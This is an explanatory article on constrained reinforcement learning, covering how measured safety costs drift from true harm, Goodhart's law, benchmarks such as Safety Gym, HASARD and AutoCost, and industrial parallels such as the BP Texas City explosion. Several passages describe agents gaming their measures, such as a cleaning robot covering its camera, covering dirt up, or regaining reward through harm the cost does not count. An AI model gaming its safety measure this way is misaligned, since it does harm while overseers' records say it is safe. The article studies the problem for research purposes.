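# When measured safety costs stop tracking real danger in trained agents

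## Safety costs, true harm and the gap between them

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, or agent, acts in an environment (a simulated street, a warehouse, a conversation) and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training gradually changes the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, so that it collects more reward. When some behaviour would be dangerous, designers often add a second number, the safety cost, which the agent incurs whenever an event or state they have listed as unsafe occurs. A delivery robot might earn reward for each box it delivers and incur a cost of 1 each time it bumps into a person.

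Designers use the safety cost as a measurable proxy for the damage they care about. An agent with a low safety cost may be doing little harm, or it may be doing harm that the cost does not count, and designers cannot tell which from the cost alone.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

The simplest way to use a safety cost is to subtract it from the reward at a fixed rate. OpenAI illustrated why this works badly when it released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for research on safe learning. In its example, a self-driving car earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the pay is high enough relative to the fine, reckless driving is more profitable. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in the Safety Gym paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that designers have no formula for turning a desired level of safety into a penalty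 they could check before training. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too severe may keep the agent from learning anything.

Their remedy is to fix the acceptable outcome and let the algorithm find the price. The standard formal setting for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which they credit to work by Altman in 1999 and which recent training methods such as *SGPC* (2026) still use. In a Markov decision process, the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The constrained version adds a cost to the reward and sets a cost budget, written d. Write π for a policy, J_R(π) for the total reward it can expect to collect, and J_C(π) for the total cost it can expect to incur. The problem is then:

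maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

"Expected" here means the average over many runs. A designer can impose several costs, each with its own budget. Some versions weight later rewards and costs less than earlier ones. A person chooses d in every version.

Many algorithms solve this problem with a Lagrange multiplier, a variable price on cost, written λ. They train the agent to maximise

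J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

while adjusting λ as training proceeds. If the agent overspends its budget, λ rises in proportion to the excess, and costly behaviour becomes less worthwhile. If the agent underspends, λ falls, though never below zero. In the example of the car, the fine climbs until the car's collisions come down to the rate that the designer accepted at the outset.

The method is effective at reducing the measured cost. Ray and colleagues added a multiplier to PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and ran both versions in 18 simulated environments. On average, the multiplier cut the amount by which cost exceeded the budget to about 3% of what PPO alone produced, but it also cut reward to 24% of PPO's. An agent under a cost budget can therefore have a lot of reward to regain, and it can regain it through any behaviour that earns reward without registering as cost.

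### True harm

The true harm of a policy, J_H(π), is the damage we expect it to do, whether or not the safety cost includes that damage. To calculate it, one would list every kind of damaging event, multiply the expected number of each by a weight for its severity, and add the results.

Some invented figures show how far J_C and J_H can diverge. Suppose the cost is 1 for any collision, and the budget is 0.005 per trip. An early version of the car scrapes its bumper 100 times in 10,000 trips and has no worse collisions. Its cost is 0.01 per trip, double the budget. A later version drives faster and handles better. It has 20 collisions in 10,000 trips, one of them fatal, so its cost is 0.002 per trip, well within budget. If a scrape has a severity of 1 and a death a severity of 10,000, harm per trip rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01 to about 1, while the cost fell by four fifths.

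Refining the budget does not fix this by itself. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that some researchers account for rare events by replacing the expected cost with a risk measure such as CVaR, the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. But the measured cost still determines which outcomes count as worst. If a fatal crash and a scrape each cost 1, the "worst" runs are those with the most contacts.

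Training on J_H directly is difficult, partly because disasters are rare. If a policy causes a disaster once in a million episodes, a training run of 100,000 episodes will contain no disaster about nine times in ten, and the agent will have nothing to learn from. Waiting for more disasters is not a solution outside a simulator, and a simulator contains only the kinds of damage that somebody programmed into it. Harm can also appear long after the episode ends, or fall on people the sensors do not cover. Reasonable people also disagree about the severity weights.

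Researchers have built formal models in which the agent cannot directly measure true harm. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026), a true safety function exists, but the agent cannot evaluate it and must rely on a learned approximation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats both the cost function and the budget as unknowns that the system must infer from people's preferences. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) withholds the true objective from its simulated cleaning agent because a deployed agent would not have it either. The agent incurs a cost for the two tricks its designers had identified, covering dirt up and ending an episode with undelivered dirt, but a third trick would incur none.

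A safety constraint can guarantee a limit only on the cost it measures. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), Wendl, As and colleagues prove that their method keeps an agent within its cost budget, with high probability, in every episode of learning. They also write that separating reward from cost prevents an agent from pursuing reward through harmful behaviour. The proof bounds only the measured cost, J_C, so this broader claim holds only for harmful behaviour that the cost covers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that the reward may be misleading but that any safety constraints are correct.

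In 2019, Ray and colleagues responded to critics who held that constraints merely move the problem, since designers can get a cost function wrong just as they can a reward function. They replied that designers can learn costs from human data too, and that a rule such as not striking a human applies whatever the agent is building. This is a fair argument for specifying costs separately from rewards, but it doesn't ensure that the specified costs cover every harm.

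### Three ways a cost can fail

A cost can be wrong from the start. If the car's cost counts contact with other vehicles but leaves out cyclists the car forces off the road, it understates the harm done by even the first, clumsiest version of the policy. Someone who reads the specification closely might find the fault before any training.

A cost can also track harm well until training changes the behaviour. Early in training, different kinds of bad driving occur together. A car that often bumps into things also brakes late and drifts out of its lane, so counting bumps ranks drivers correctly. Training then reduces bumps specifically, perhaps by teaching the car to slip through small gaps at speed, and the count is no longer a good guide to the other faults. Strictly speaking, the cost was wrong from the start because it never covered speed or distance, but a designer who compared it with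 harm on the early policies would have found good agreement. Only a later comparison would have exposed the problem.

Measured cost can also stop tracking harm when the policy stays the same but the setting changes. A car trained at city speeds might be deployed on a motorway, where the same number of collisions does far more damage. Wendl and colleagues bound the gap between simulator and reality in how the world responds to the agent's actions, but they assume that the cost function stays the same.

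Drift is a change, during training or use, in how well the safety cost tracks true harm. It can happen because training erodes the agreement between the two or because the setting changes. A cost that was wrong from the start may stay equally wrong throughout, without any drift. Given an independent measure of harm, one can tell the two causes of drift apart by comparing early and late policies in the same setting, or the same policy in an old setting and a new one.

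### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it as a means of control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the popular version is more general: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms. In their basic model, a regulator cannot observe its true goal and so permits only those states that score above a threshold on a proxy. A cost budget is the same device with the sign reversed: it admits policies whose recorded cost is low enough. The four variants, each with a safety example, are:

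- *Regressional.* Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Of a hundred versions of a driving agent, the one with the fewest collisions in a short test is probably a good driver and probably a lucky one too.
- *Extremal.* Selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A sensor that registers collisions reliably at city speeds may fail in the violent crashes of a much faster policy.
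- *Causal.* The regulator acts on the measure, or on something that links it to the goal, and breaks the connection. An engineer makes the collision sensor less sensitive to stop false alarms; recorded collisions fall, and the driving is as dangerous as before.
- *Adversarial.* An agent whose goals differ from the regulator's exploits the measure. A cleaning robot that pays for every spill its camera detects covers the camera.

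The adversarial variant does not require malice. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The regulator's incentive creates the divergence in that case, and a designer who trains an agent against a cost is in a similar position. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the extremal variant involves a sharp change in behaviour as optimisation grows stronger, which may make it the hardest variant to foresee.

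Under their definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. Goodhart's law therefore covers only costs that fail because training changed the agent's behaviour. It does not cover a cost that was a poor proxy from the start, or one that becomes a poor proxy when the agent moves to the motorway, which can happen without any optimisation.

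Pressure on a proxy does not always do damage, either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats the measured proxy M as the true goal G plus an error, and examines what happens to G as selection pushes M higher. If goal and error both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the error, G keeps improving, but more slowly than M. When the error is independent of the goal and has half its variance, about two thirds of each gain in M is a gain in G. The result reverses when the error has a heavy tail (enormous errors are rare but not negligible) and large errors tend to occur where G is poor. High values of M then come mostly from error, and the expected G falls towards its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had already found such a reversal for heavy-tailed errors that are independent of the goal.

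Rare disasters that a cost fails to record look more like the heavy-tailed case, since the error is largest where harm is greatest. The match is loose, because the theorems are about chosen distributions and a recorded cost stops at zero, whereas M can improve without limit. They still show that a cost can agree closely with harm across ordinary behaviour and be a bad thing to minimise hard. The strength of the optimisation also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, for misspecified rewards, a sufficiently capable optimiser brings about catastrophe unless the specification is astronomically detailed, while an optimiser with tight enough limits can still do better than the status quo.

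### Personal safety and process safety

Companies in heavy industry have also long measured and rewarded a safety number. Engineers in refining and chemicals distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means protecting workers from everyday injuries such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one person at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires, explosions and other major plant failures, which can kill many people at once, including neighbours of the site. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up after an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, based its review on this distinction.

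The usual safety measure is the recordable injury rate, which is the number of injuries and illnesses that employers record under US workplace rules per 100 full-time workers a year. A leak that hurts nobody doesn't raise the rate, even if it nearly caused an explosion. Yet the panel found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, and that BP "was not alone in this practice". According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), BP relied exclusively on personal safety measures in its incentive programmes, performance contracts and plant goals. The same report quotes the process safety expert Trevor Kletz, who observed that in many of the accidents he had studied, the companies had very low rates of injuries causing lost work time and had grown complacent as a result. The board also found, as CBS News reported, that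 the US workplace safety regulator's focus on sites with high injury rates had reduced its attention to rarer, catastrophic incidents.

If the refineries are compared to a trained agent, the injury rate corresponds to J_C, the bonuses and inspections to the pressure that training applies, and the explosions to the part of J_H that the cost leaves out. The parallel is imperfect, because no algorithm adjusted the refineries' behaviour step by step, and managers had other information, including explicit warnings, that an agent in training would lack. The injury rate was also the wrong measure of process safety from the start, because it had never counted leaks or corroded pipes. Rewarding it may also have drawn money and attention away from the plant, and so widened the gap over time, but low injury rates before a disaster are not enough to establish this.

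## What hand-written costs record and what they drop

Since 2019, researchers have used simulated benchmarks to compare algorithms that train agents under a cost budget. These costs are easy to trace because a few lines of published code define how danger is converted into a number, whereas a refinery's injury rate depends on several people's judgement about each injury.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI's Safety Gym puts a simulated robot in a cluttered arena. The robot may be Point, which turns and moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs. It earns reward for reaching a series of goals, pressing the correct buttons or pushing a box to a target. Ray and colleagues built five kinds of unsafe element to put in its way:

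| Element | What it is in the simulation | When the robot incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the ground with no physical substance | On entering the circle |
| Vase | A small block that stands for a fragile object | On touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A rigid, immovable barrier | On touching it |
| Button | A possible target in the button task | On pressing the wrong one |
| Gremlin | An object that moves quickly around the arena | On touching it |

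By default, the cost is 1 in any time step with an unsafe interaction and 0 in any other. The simulator outputs a separate cost for each kind of element, but Ray and colleagues combined them into one number for their experiments. If several costs are positive in the same step, the total is still 1, according to a code comment in ALF, a reinforcement learning library that can load Safety Gym.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25, so a robot could spend an average of 2.5% of its time in unsafe interactions.

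The baseline results show how hard it was to train the robots to work within that budget. Adding a Lagrange multiplier to TRPO, a training algorithm related to PPO, removed about 98% of the excess cost that plain PPO produced, but kept only a third of PPO's reward. CPO, which recalculates the penalty on cost from scratch at each update, kept 78% of the reward but also 59% of the excess. The Doggo robot did worst. With PPO and a multiplier, it stayed close to its budget but earned almost no reward, so its low cost came from not having learned the task.

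### What later benchmarks changed

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite with more robots, more tasks, several agents acting at once and new kinds of cost. In one group of tasks, a robot earns more by running faster but incurs a cost linked to its velocity. In another, it incurs a cost when it crosses a wall out of the safe area. The benchmark is still in use, and *SB-TRPO* (2025), which tests a new algorithm on it, notes that the scale of the cost depends on the task. A total of 25 may therefore represent different amounts of danger in different tasks.

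Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GUARD*, made hazards harder to avoid. Some float in three dimensions, and "ghosts" move slowly towards the robot. When they replaced eight static hazards with eight ghosts, an algorithm that ignored cost incurred more cost with every robot they tried. But the rule for computing cost stayed the same, so a step inside a pursuing ghost adds as much cost as a step inside a static hazard.

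*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a benchmark that runs on the engine of the video game Doom, made the largest change to the cost itself. Most of its costs grow with severity. In a task where the agent must descend a cave, the cost is the health it loses by falling. Drops of up to 96 units do no damage, and each further unit takes 0.1 points of health. Ten drops of 90 units therefore add no cost, while a single drop of 596 units adds a cost of 50. In another task, the agent fires rockets at enemies, and the cost is the number of bystanders it kills. One task keeps the older rule, with a cost of 1 for each harmful item the agent picks up.

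### Which events count, and what the sensors register

The recorded cost in Safety Gym comes from a short calculation. For n episodes,

recorded cost = (1/n) × the sum, over all episodes i and steps t, of c(i, t),

where c(i, t) is 1 if the system registers at least one listed event in that step, and 0 if it does not. Training tries to keep this average at or below d. Information can disappear at every stage, beginning with the list of events.

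Level 1 of Safety Gym's goal task includes a vase, but the robot incurs no cost for hitting it. The same is true of the pillar in level 1 of the pushing task. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation still lists the active constraint on the vase as "nothing", and in the benchmark's code a new object carries no cost unless the designer turns one on. Suppose two robots each spend 20 steps per episode inside hazards, but one drives around the vase while the other knocks it over every time. Both have a recorded cost of 20 per episode, so after 100 episodes the record doesn't show that the second robot has knocked over the vase 100 times.

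The *Cost Function* page in the documentation for MASA-Safe-RL, a software library, separates two steps that most benchmarks combine. The software first labels the current state, for example as "in hazard" or "touching vase", and the cost function then converts the set of labels into a number. A designer can adjust the numbers, but an event with no label can't affect the cost. Low and Kumar (2025) point out in *TraCeS* that a complete specification would require designers to anticipate all possible unsafe behaviour, which is why *TraCeS* learns costs from labelled examples instead.

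Even an event on the list adds to the cost only if the system detects it. Detection is easy in a simulator, which stores the position of every object. The robot senses its surroundings through simulated lidar, a ring of distance readings, but the simulator computes the cost from the true state of the world. At the higher levels of HASARD's item-collecting task, the lights go out periodically, and the agent can no longer see which items are harmful. The game engine still tracks them, so the agent still incurs a cost for picking one up.

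A physical robot has no such engine, so its cost has to come from sensors on the robot or nearby. Suppose a warehouse robot touches obstacles in 40 steps of each episode, and its bumper registers 60% of those contacts. The recorded cost is 24, just inside a budget of 25, while the true count is 40. The missed contacts will seldom be a random sample, because a bumper misses contacts on the sides it doesn't cover, and how often the robot touches obstacles on those sides depends on its policy. The designer therefore usually can't measure the miss rate once and correct for it.

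### Severity

A yes-or-no cost does not record how bad an event was. Suppose a hazard has a radius of 0.2, and one robot clips it, reaching a point 0.19 from the centre, while another drives through the middle. Under the default rule, both incur a cost of 1 in that step. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) instead set the cost of entering a hazard equal to the depth of the intrusion, which gives 0.01 for the first robot and 0.2 for the second, a twentyfold difference.

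Combining all the elements into one number has a similar effect. A robot that spends 20 steps inside a hazard while also pushing a vase has a cost of 20, the same as a robot that spends 20 steps in the hazard and touches nothing. The simulator's separate outputs would add up to 40 for the first robot.

Yes-or-no costs still have good points in their favour. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a method for controlling agents' behaviour, restricts costs to this form because they are easier to specify. The designer only has to say whether an event has happened. The budget is also easy to read, since 25 in 1,000 steps means the event may occur in 2.5% of steps. A budget of 25 "units of harm" has no clear meaning until someone defines the units.

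HASARD's graded costs show how much depends on those definitions. In a task about shooting explosive barrels, the cost is the number of bystanders killed plus 0.04 for each point of health the agent loses. The agent starts with 100 points, so losing all of them adds 4 to the cost, the same as killing four bystanders. Someone chose the 0.04 weight, and a different weight would produce different behaviour.

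A hand-written cost can also miss less severe harm. Tomilin and colleagues summarise the cost in the rocket task as harm to neutral characters, but their formula counts only deaths. A neutral character has 60 points of health at level 1 and 20 at level 3, so the same 30 points of damage add 1 to the cost at level 3 and nothing at level 1, unless a later blast kills the character.

### Totals and unbroken danger

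When the cost of each step is yes-or-no, adding up costs over an episode only counts the costly steps, which can rank a mild event as worse than a severe one. A robot that leans gently on a pillar for 30 steps gets a total cost of 30, while one that hits the pillar at full speed and bounces off after 2 steps gets a total of 2.

The timing of an event can also matter, because Ji and colleagues use the version of the constraint that discounts later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a common setting, a collision at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. Discounting makes learning more stable in long tasks, but it gives little weight to late collisions, which can injure people just as badly as early ones.

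Ray and colleagues recommended judging a training run by its cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps. They argued that equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal amounts of risk, but they knew this was an assumption and conceded that a run with wild swings in cost could have the same rate as a steady one.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, challenged the assumption directly. They argue that one long violation is more harmful than a few brief ones, and they illustrate it with two paths of similar total cost. The longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps is 8 on one path and 3 on the other. Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps or EMCC, works as follows:

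1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of costly steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest of these values in each batch of episodes collected for training.
3. Average the results over the batches in one third of the training run, keeping only the worst batches if the aim is to examine the most dangerous behaviour.

They tested five algorithms on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and on Circle2D, a small task they designed in which the agent must approach a target without entering a forbidden region. At the hardest level of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11, but their EMCC values in the last third of training were 0.20 and 0.50, respectively. In a 50-step episode, those values correspond to unbroken runs of about 10 and 25 steps.

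The work also shows that total cost can mislead when episodes vary in length. In one Safety-Gymnasium task, a one-legged robot must hop forward without going too fast, and the episode can end early. In the first third of training, TRPO with a multiplier had a lower average cost per episode than SAC-LB, but its episodes were also much shorter. Its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76. For example, a hypothetical robot that is unsafe for 80 of the 100 steps before its episode ends has a total cost of 80, while one that is unsafe for 200 of 1,000 steps has a total of 200. The first robot has the lower total, even though it was in danger for four times as large a share of its time.

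EMCC can also miss unsafe behavior. In three of the four Circle2D levels, TRPO with a multiplier learned to drive straight through the forbidden region. It finished with an average cost of 9 or more against a limit of 5, yet it had the lowest EMCC values in the later stages of training because the straight route was short. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve. EMCC is also computed from the same yes-or-no signal. It captures the pattern of violations over time, which a total loses, but it still counts a single fatal step as a run of one.

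### Averages and budgets

The constraint applies to the average cost over episodes, so it can be met even when some episodes are terrible. If 99 episodes pass without incident and the robot spends all 1,000 steps of the hundredth inside a hazard, the average is 10, well within a budget of 25.

Eckel and colleagues report a real example. After training on the Safety-Gymnasium version of the goal task, CPO had an average cost of 42.6, and the worse half of its episodes averaged 85.2. Since 85.2 is twice the overall average and costs can't be negative, every episode in the better half must have had a cost of zero. WCSAC had almost the same average, 42.0, but its worse half averaged 73.1, so its costs were spread more evenly across its episodes. Comparing only the overall averages would miss this difference. Constraints on the tail of the cost distribution, or on each individual state, address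 this particular problem.

The last number in the calculation is the budget. Ray and colleagues defend using a threshold by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the function doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. This is reasonable if someone derived the budget from an acceptable level of harm, but benchmark budgets aren't set that way. Tomilin and colleagues set HASARD's defaults by experiment, so that the tasks would be a substantial challenge with some margin for error. In the rocket task, the default of 5 allows an average of five dead bystanders per one-minute episode. *Safe CoR* (2024) uses thresholds of 0.025 and 0.02 for two tasks in Safety Gym. If these are costs per step, they amount to 25 and 20 per episode, and switching from one to the other changes which robots pass as safe even though they behave the same.

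Agents also tend to use up the budget. PPOPID, which adjusts the multiplier with a feedback controller, was arguably the best algorithm in the HASARD tests. At level 1, its average cost was within 5% of the budget in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, the descent into the cave, it incurred a cost of 43.9 and earned a reward of 231.5. An agent trained simply by subtracting the cost from the reward incurred 0.69 and earned 237.7. So a policy that hardly ever fell was available and earned slightly more reward, but the cost gave an agent already within its budget of 50 no incentive to find it. Subtracting the cost does not work in every task, however, and in the rocket task it overshot the budget nearly fivefold.

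Setting the budget to zero to avoid these problems can make agents too cautious to attempt the task. HASARD includes a version in which any violation ends the episode or brings a severe penalty within the game. In that version, PPO with a multiplier earned a reward of 1.15 or less in five of the six tasks, compared with 7.5 to 42.4 under the ordinary budgets. The exception was again the cave, where the agent learned to reach the bottom safely.

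### AutoCost

A zero budget can also fail in the opposite way, when the agent keeps working but still violates the constraint. In Safety Gym, Tairan He and colleagues found that both CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier brought the average cost down to a limit of 0.5, but neither reached a limit of zero, even after their policies had stopped improving. Zhao and colleagues later reported the same difficulty in GUARD, where they set the target cost of every constrained algorithm to zero.

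This happens partly because these algorithms oscillate around the limit instead of settling on it. With a limit of 0.5, the errors above and below can cancel out. A yes-or-no cost can't fall below zero, so with a limit of zero any fluctuation leaves the average too high. He and colleagues tried negative limits to compensate. CPO came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1, but lost much of its reward, because an algorithm that can never satisfy its constraint optimizes only for the constraint. The negative limits made no difference to PPO with a multiplier.

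The cost is also sparse, because the robot incurs it only inside the hazard. A path that just misses the edge has the same cost as one that keeps well clear, so the agent receives no warning as it approaches.

He and colleagues first tried to supply that warning by hand. Writing D for the distance to the nearest hazard, they tested three costs:

- *The reduction in D at each step, counted only when it is positive.* PPO with a multiplier came close to zero violations and still earned a satisfactory reward. CPO reached zero violations quickly, but its reward suffered.
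- *A cost of 1 for any step that doesn't increase D.* Violations fell to zero or nearly zero with both algorithms, and reward collapsed.
- *The change in D, negative when the robot retreats.* Neither algorithm reached zero violations.

The third result follows from algebra. Without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel in the sum, so the total is the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. A robot can drive through a hazard and still have a total below zero if it finishes farther from danger than it began.

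AutoCost automates the search by adding a second cost to the ordinary one and looking for the version that produces the fewest violations. The added cost is a neural network with only 41 adjustable numbers, and its only input is the lidar readings for the relevant hazard. The search starts with 50 random candidates. For each candidate, it trains one agent with CPO and another with PPO and a multiplier. It then ranks the candidates by the ordinary cost of the trained agents, keeps the best tenth, and randomly changes those to produce the next generation. Once more than a tenth of the candidates achieve zero violations, it ranks them by reward.

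The added cost that won the search was a kind of safety margin. When He and colleagues mapped it, they found that the robot incurred it in the area immediately around the hazard. With this addition, both algorithms converged to zero violations in the task used for the search and in three others with a different goal, a different obstacle or both. The same happened with the Car robot. On Doggo, the result held only for PPO with a multiplier, since CPO never learned to earn a meaningful reward there with or without the added cost. The paper's abstract reports zero violations in all environments and does not mention this exception.

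The added cost also reduced reward. A hand-made margin three times the usual size reached zero violations too, but with considerably less reward, and it required the hazard's exact size and position, which a real robot may not have. The agents never brought the combined cost down to its limit of zero, because they kept incurring the added part near hazards while the ordinary part stayed at zero. The added cost worked because it continued to penalize the agents after the violations had stopped.

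AutoCost therefore fixes one specific problem, which is that the ordinary cost does not rise gradually as an agent approaches a listed hazard. Its "zero violations" means zero entries into hazards or zero contacts with pillars, depending on the task. The search used the ordinary cost to rank candidates, so it could not discover an event that the ordinary cost left out.

### Training and grading on the same cost

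Most benchmark tables report an agent's average reward and average cost, usually the same cost used in training. Such a table is good evidence of whether the algorithm can satisfy the constraint it was given, how much reward it gives up, and how many violations it commits along the way. This is useful because an algorithm that can't control a cost of known form is unlikely to control a better one.

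The table can't show whether the cost measures harm. If the specification omits the vase, breaking it adds no cost in training or evaluation. A better algorithm will improve the score whether or not the cost measures harm. Even when events are listed, agents that behave very differently can get equal scores. Tomilin and colleagues remark that many policies could produce the same reward and cost, and they publish heatmaps of where their agents go so that readers can look at the behaviour.

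A stronger test would use a held-out measure of harm, one that plays no part in training the agent or in choosing between versions of it. Ray and colleagues cite simple grid worlds, published by Leike and colleagues in 2017, that work this way. The agent learns from a visible reward, while a hidden performance function determines whether it has achieved the goal safely. The cleaning gridworld in the previous section has the same design.

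Several of the studies above partly separate the measure used to grade agents from the one used to train them. Eckel and colleagues grade agents on a quantity that their algorithms did not optimise, which reveals differences between agents with equal cost rates. But they compute it from the same record of costly steps, so any event missing from the record is also missing from the grade. AutoCost trains on one cost and reports another, but its search also used the reported cost to select the winner in the search environment. Its tests in new environments are more independent but still count the same kinds of event.

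*E2CFD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the distinction as a "cost design problem", in which the designer looks for a cost that will produce a policy with the highest possible score on a separate fitness function. That function could be a proper measure of harm. In the paper's standard example, however, it is the agent's reward if the agent's cost is within budget and a large penalty if it isn't, so the original cost still determines which policies count as safe. A language model also writes both the candidate costs and the fitness function from a description of the task, so both could easily miss a danger that the description omits.

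Researchers could run a small held-out test in Safety Gym using the vase at level 1, which is a physical object whose position the simulator already tracks. They could train agents under the ordinary cost, count how often each one hits the vase, and compare that count with the recorded cost as training proceeds. If contacts with the vase rose while the recorded cost fell, the test would show the two measures diverging.

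## Whether small injuries predict large accidents

Industrial safety managers had long taught that small and large accidents come from the same faults, so companies such as BP that judged their plants by injury rates had reason to think that a site with few cuts and sprains would also have few explosions. If that were true, the injury rate would be an excellent safety cost, because injuries are common enough to measure every year, while a given site might not have an explosion in decades. Researchers have since tested the theory on chemical plants, construction companies and mines.

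### The accident triangle

The theory comes from Herbert Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company, who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He proposed that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety trainers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked for an insurer, used data on about 1.75 million accidents at 297 companies to produce a four-level version. His ratio was 1 serious injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. Companies rarely recorded near misses, so Bird's team estimated the last figure from interviews with workers.

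Nobody can now check Heinrich's ratio. Yorio and Moore report in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (2018) that Heinrich analysed about 50,000 incidents, but that the original data are not available. Moore, Yorio and colleagues add in *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) that it is unclear whether the data came from one workplace or a whole industry.

The pyramid's general shape is less controversial. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) notes that some form of pyramid appears in most countries' accident statistics, as expected, since mild outcomes are more common than severe ones in almost any collection of accidents. Krause (2011), in *Accidents just happen?*, separates this descriptive claim from the predictive claim that reducing small injuries will reduce serious injuries in proportion. Only the predictive claim would justify using an injury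 rate as a proxy for disasters, and it does not follow from the shape. For example, a factory's accidents could form a pyramid with 29 cut fingers in the packing hall and one boiler explosion, but better gloves would prevent cuts without making another explosion less likely.

Later editions of Heinrich's book state the ratio for 330 accidents of the same kind involving the same person. This much narrower claim describes how 330 falls from similar ladders might turn out, and has no bearing on whether ladder falls predict boiler explosions.

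Krause, a safety consultant, argues that US national figures refute the claim that small injuries predict large accidents, because small injuries declined while serious and fatal ones stayed level. His figures are not good evidence for this. His death counts cover only 2009 (4,551) and 2010 (4,547). The official count was 5,764 in 2004, so deaths fell by about a fifth over the next five years. By his own figures, injuries that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer fell by 23% over the same period. Krause concedes that the recession distorted the injury numbers, and it presumably affected deaths too. National totals also combine thousands of workplaces, so they can't show whether the sites that reduced small injuries were the ones that avoided large accidents.

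### Injury rates and chemical accidents

*Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) is the most direct test for process safety because it compared individual sites. US facilities that store large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals must give the Environmental Protection Agency a history of their chemical accidents. The workplace safety regulator collects injury and illness records. The researchers matched 1,086 facilities across the two databases by name and address for 1996 to 2000.

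They divided the chemical accidents into two overlapping groups. One contained accidents that injured anybody, on or off the site. The other contained accidents that killed someone, did at least $100,000 of property damage, harmed the environment, or forced people to evacuate or shelter indoors. They then compared the recordable injury rates of sites that had and had not had such an accident:

| Type of chemical accident | Average injury rate, sites with an accident | Average injury rate, sites without | p-value | p-value after allowing for hazard |
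|---|---|---|---|---|
| With injuries | 3.36 (95 sites) | 3.42 (985 sites) | 0.057 | 0.14 |
| With other serious consequences | 2.62 (53 sites) | 3.46 (1,027 sites) | 0.039 | 0.091 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real link. In both rows, the sites with accidents had *lower* injury rates, by 2% and 24%. The p-value can be as low as 0.057 for a 2% difference because the test compared the sites' rankings, not their averages. Injury rates varied widely among the 95 accident sites, so a few very high rates probably pulled up the average.

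Low injury rates don't cause chemical accidents, of course. The likelier explanation is that different industries have different dangers. Poultry processors injure many workers but hold modest amounts of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants do the reverse. Elliott and colleagues therefore gave each site a hazard score:

hazard score = the sum, over all listed chemicals on site, of log₂(largest quantity held ÷ reporting threshold).

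A site scores 2 if it holds four times the threshold amount of one chemical, or twice the threshold amount of each of two chemicals. The regulator sets lower thresholds for more dangerous chemicals, so the score reflects both quantity and danger. Sites with higher scores tended to have lower injury rates (a rank correlation of −0.44). After the researchers controlled for the score, neither link was statistically significant.

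In Elliott and colleagues' study, sites with the highest injury rates, more than 10 recordable injuries per 100 workers a year, did seem more likely to have had a chemical accident with injuries. The pattern was similar among food manufacturers and chemical manufacturers separately, but it could easily have been chance (p-values of 0.13 and 0.46). The two measures also overlap, because a worker hurt in a chemical release can count towards the site's injury rate. The researchers concluded that there was "only weak evidence" that everyday safety is a foundation for preventing major accidents. They found no support for treating a low injury rate as a sign of low accident risk, and limited support for treating a high one as a warning.

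The study was too small to rule out a moderate link. Based on the averages and spreads in the first row, sites with accidents could have had injury rates anywhere from about 40% lower to 35% higher than the rest (a rough 95% range, before adjusting for hazard). The second row is based on only 53 sites.

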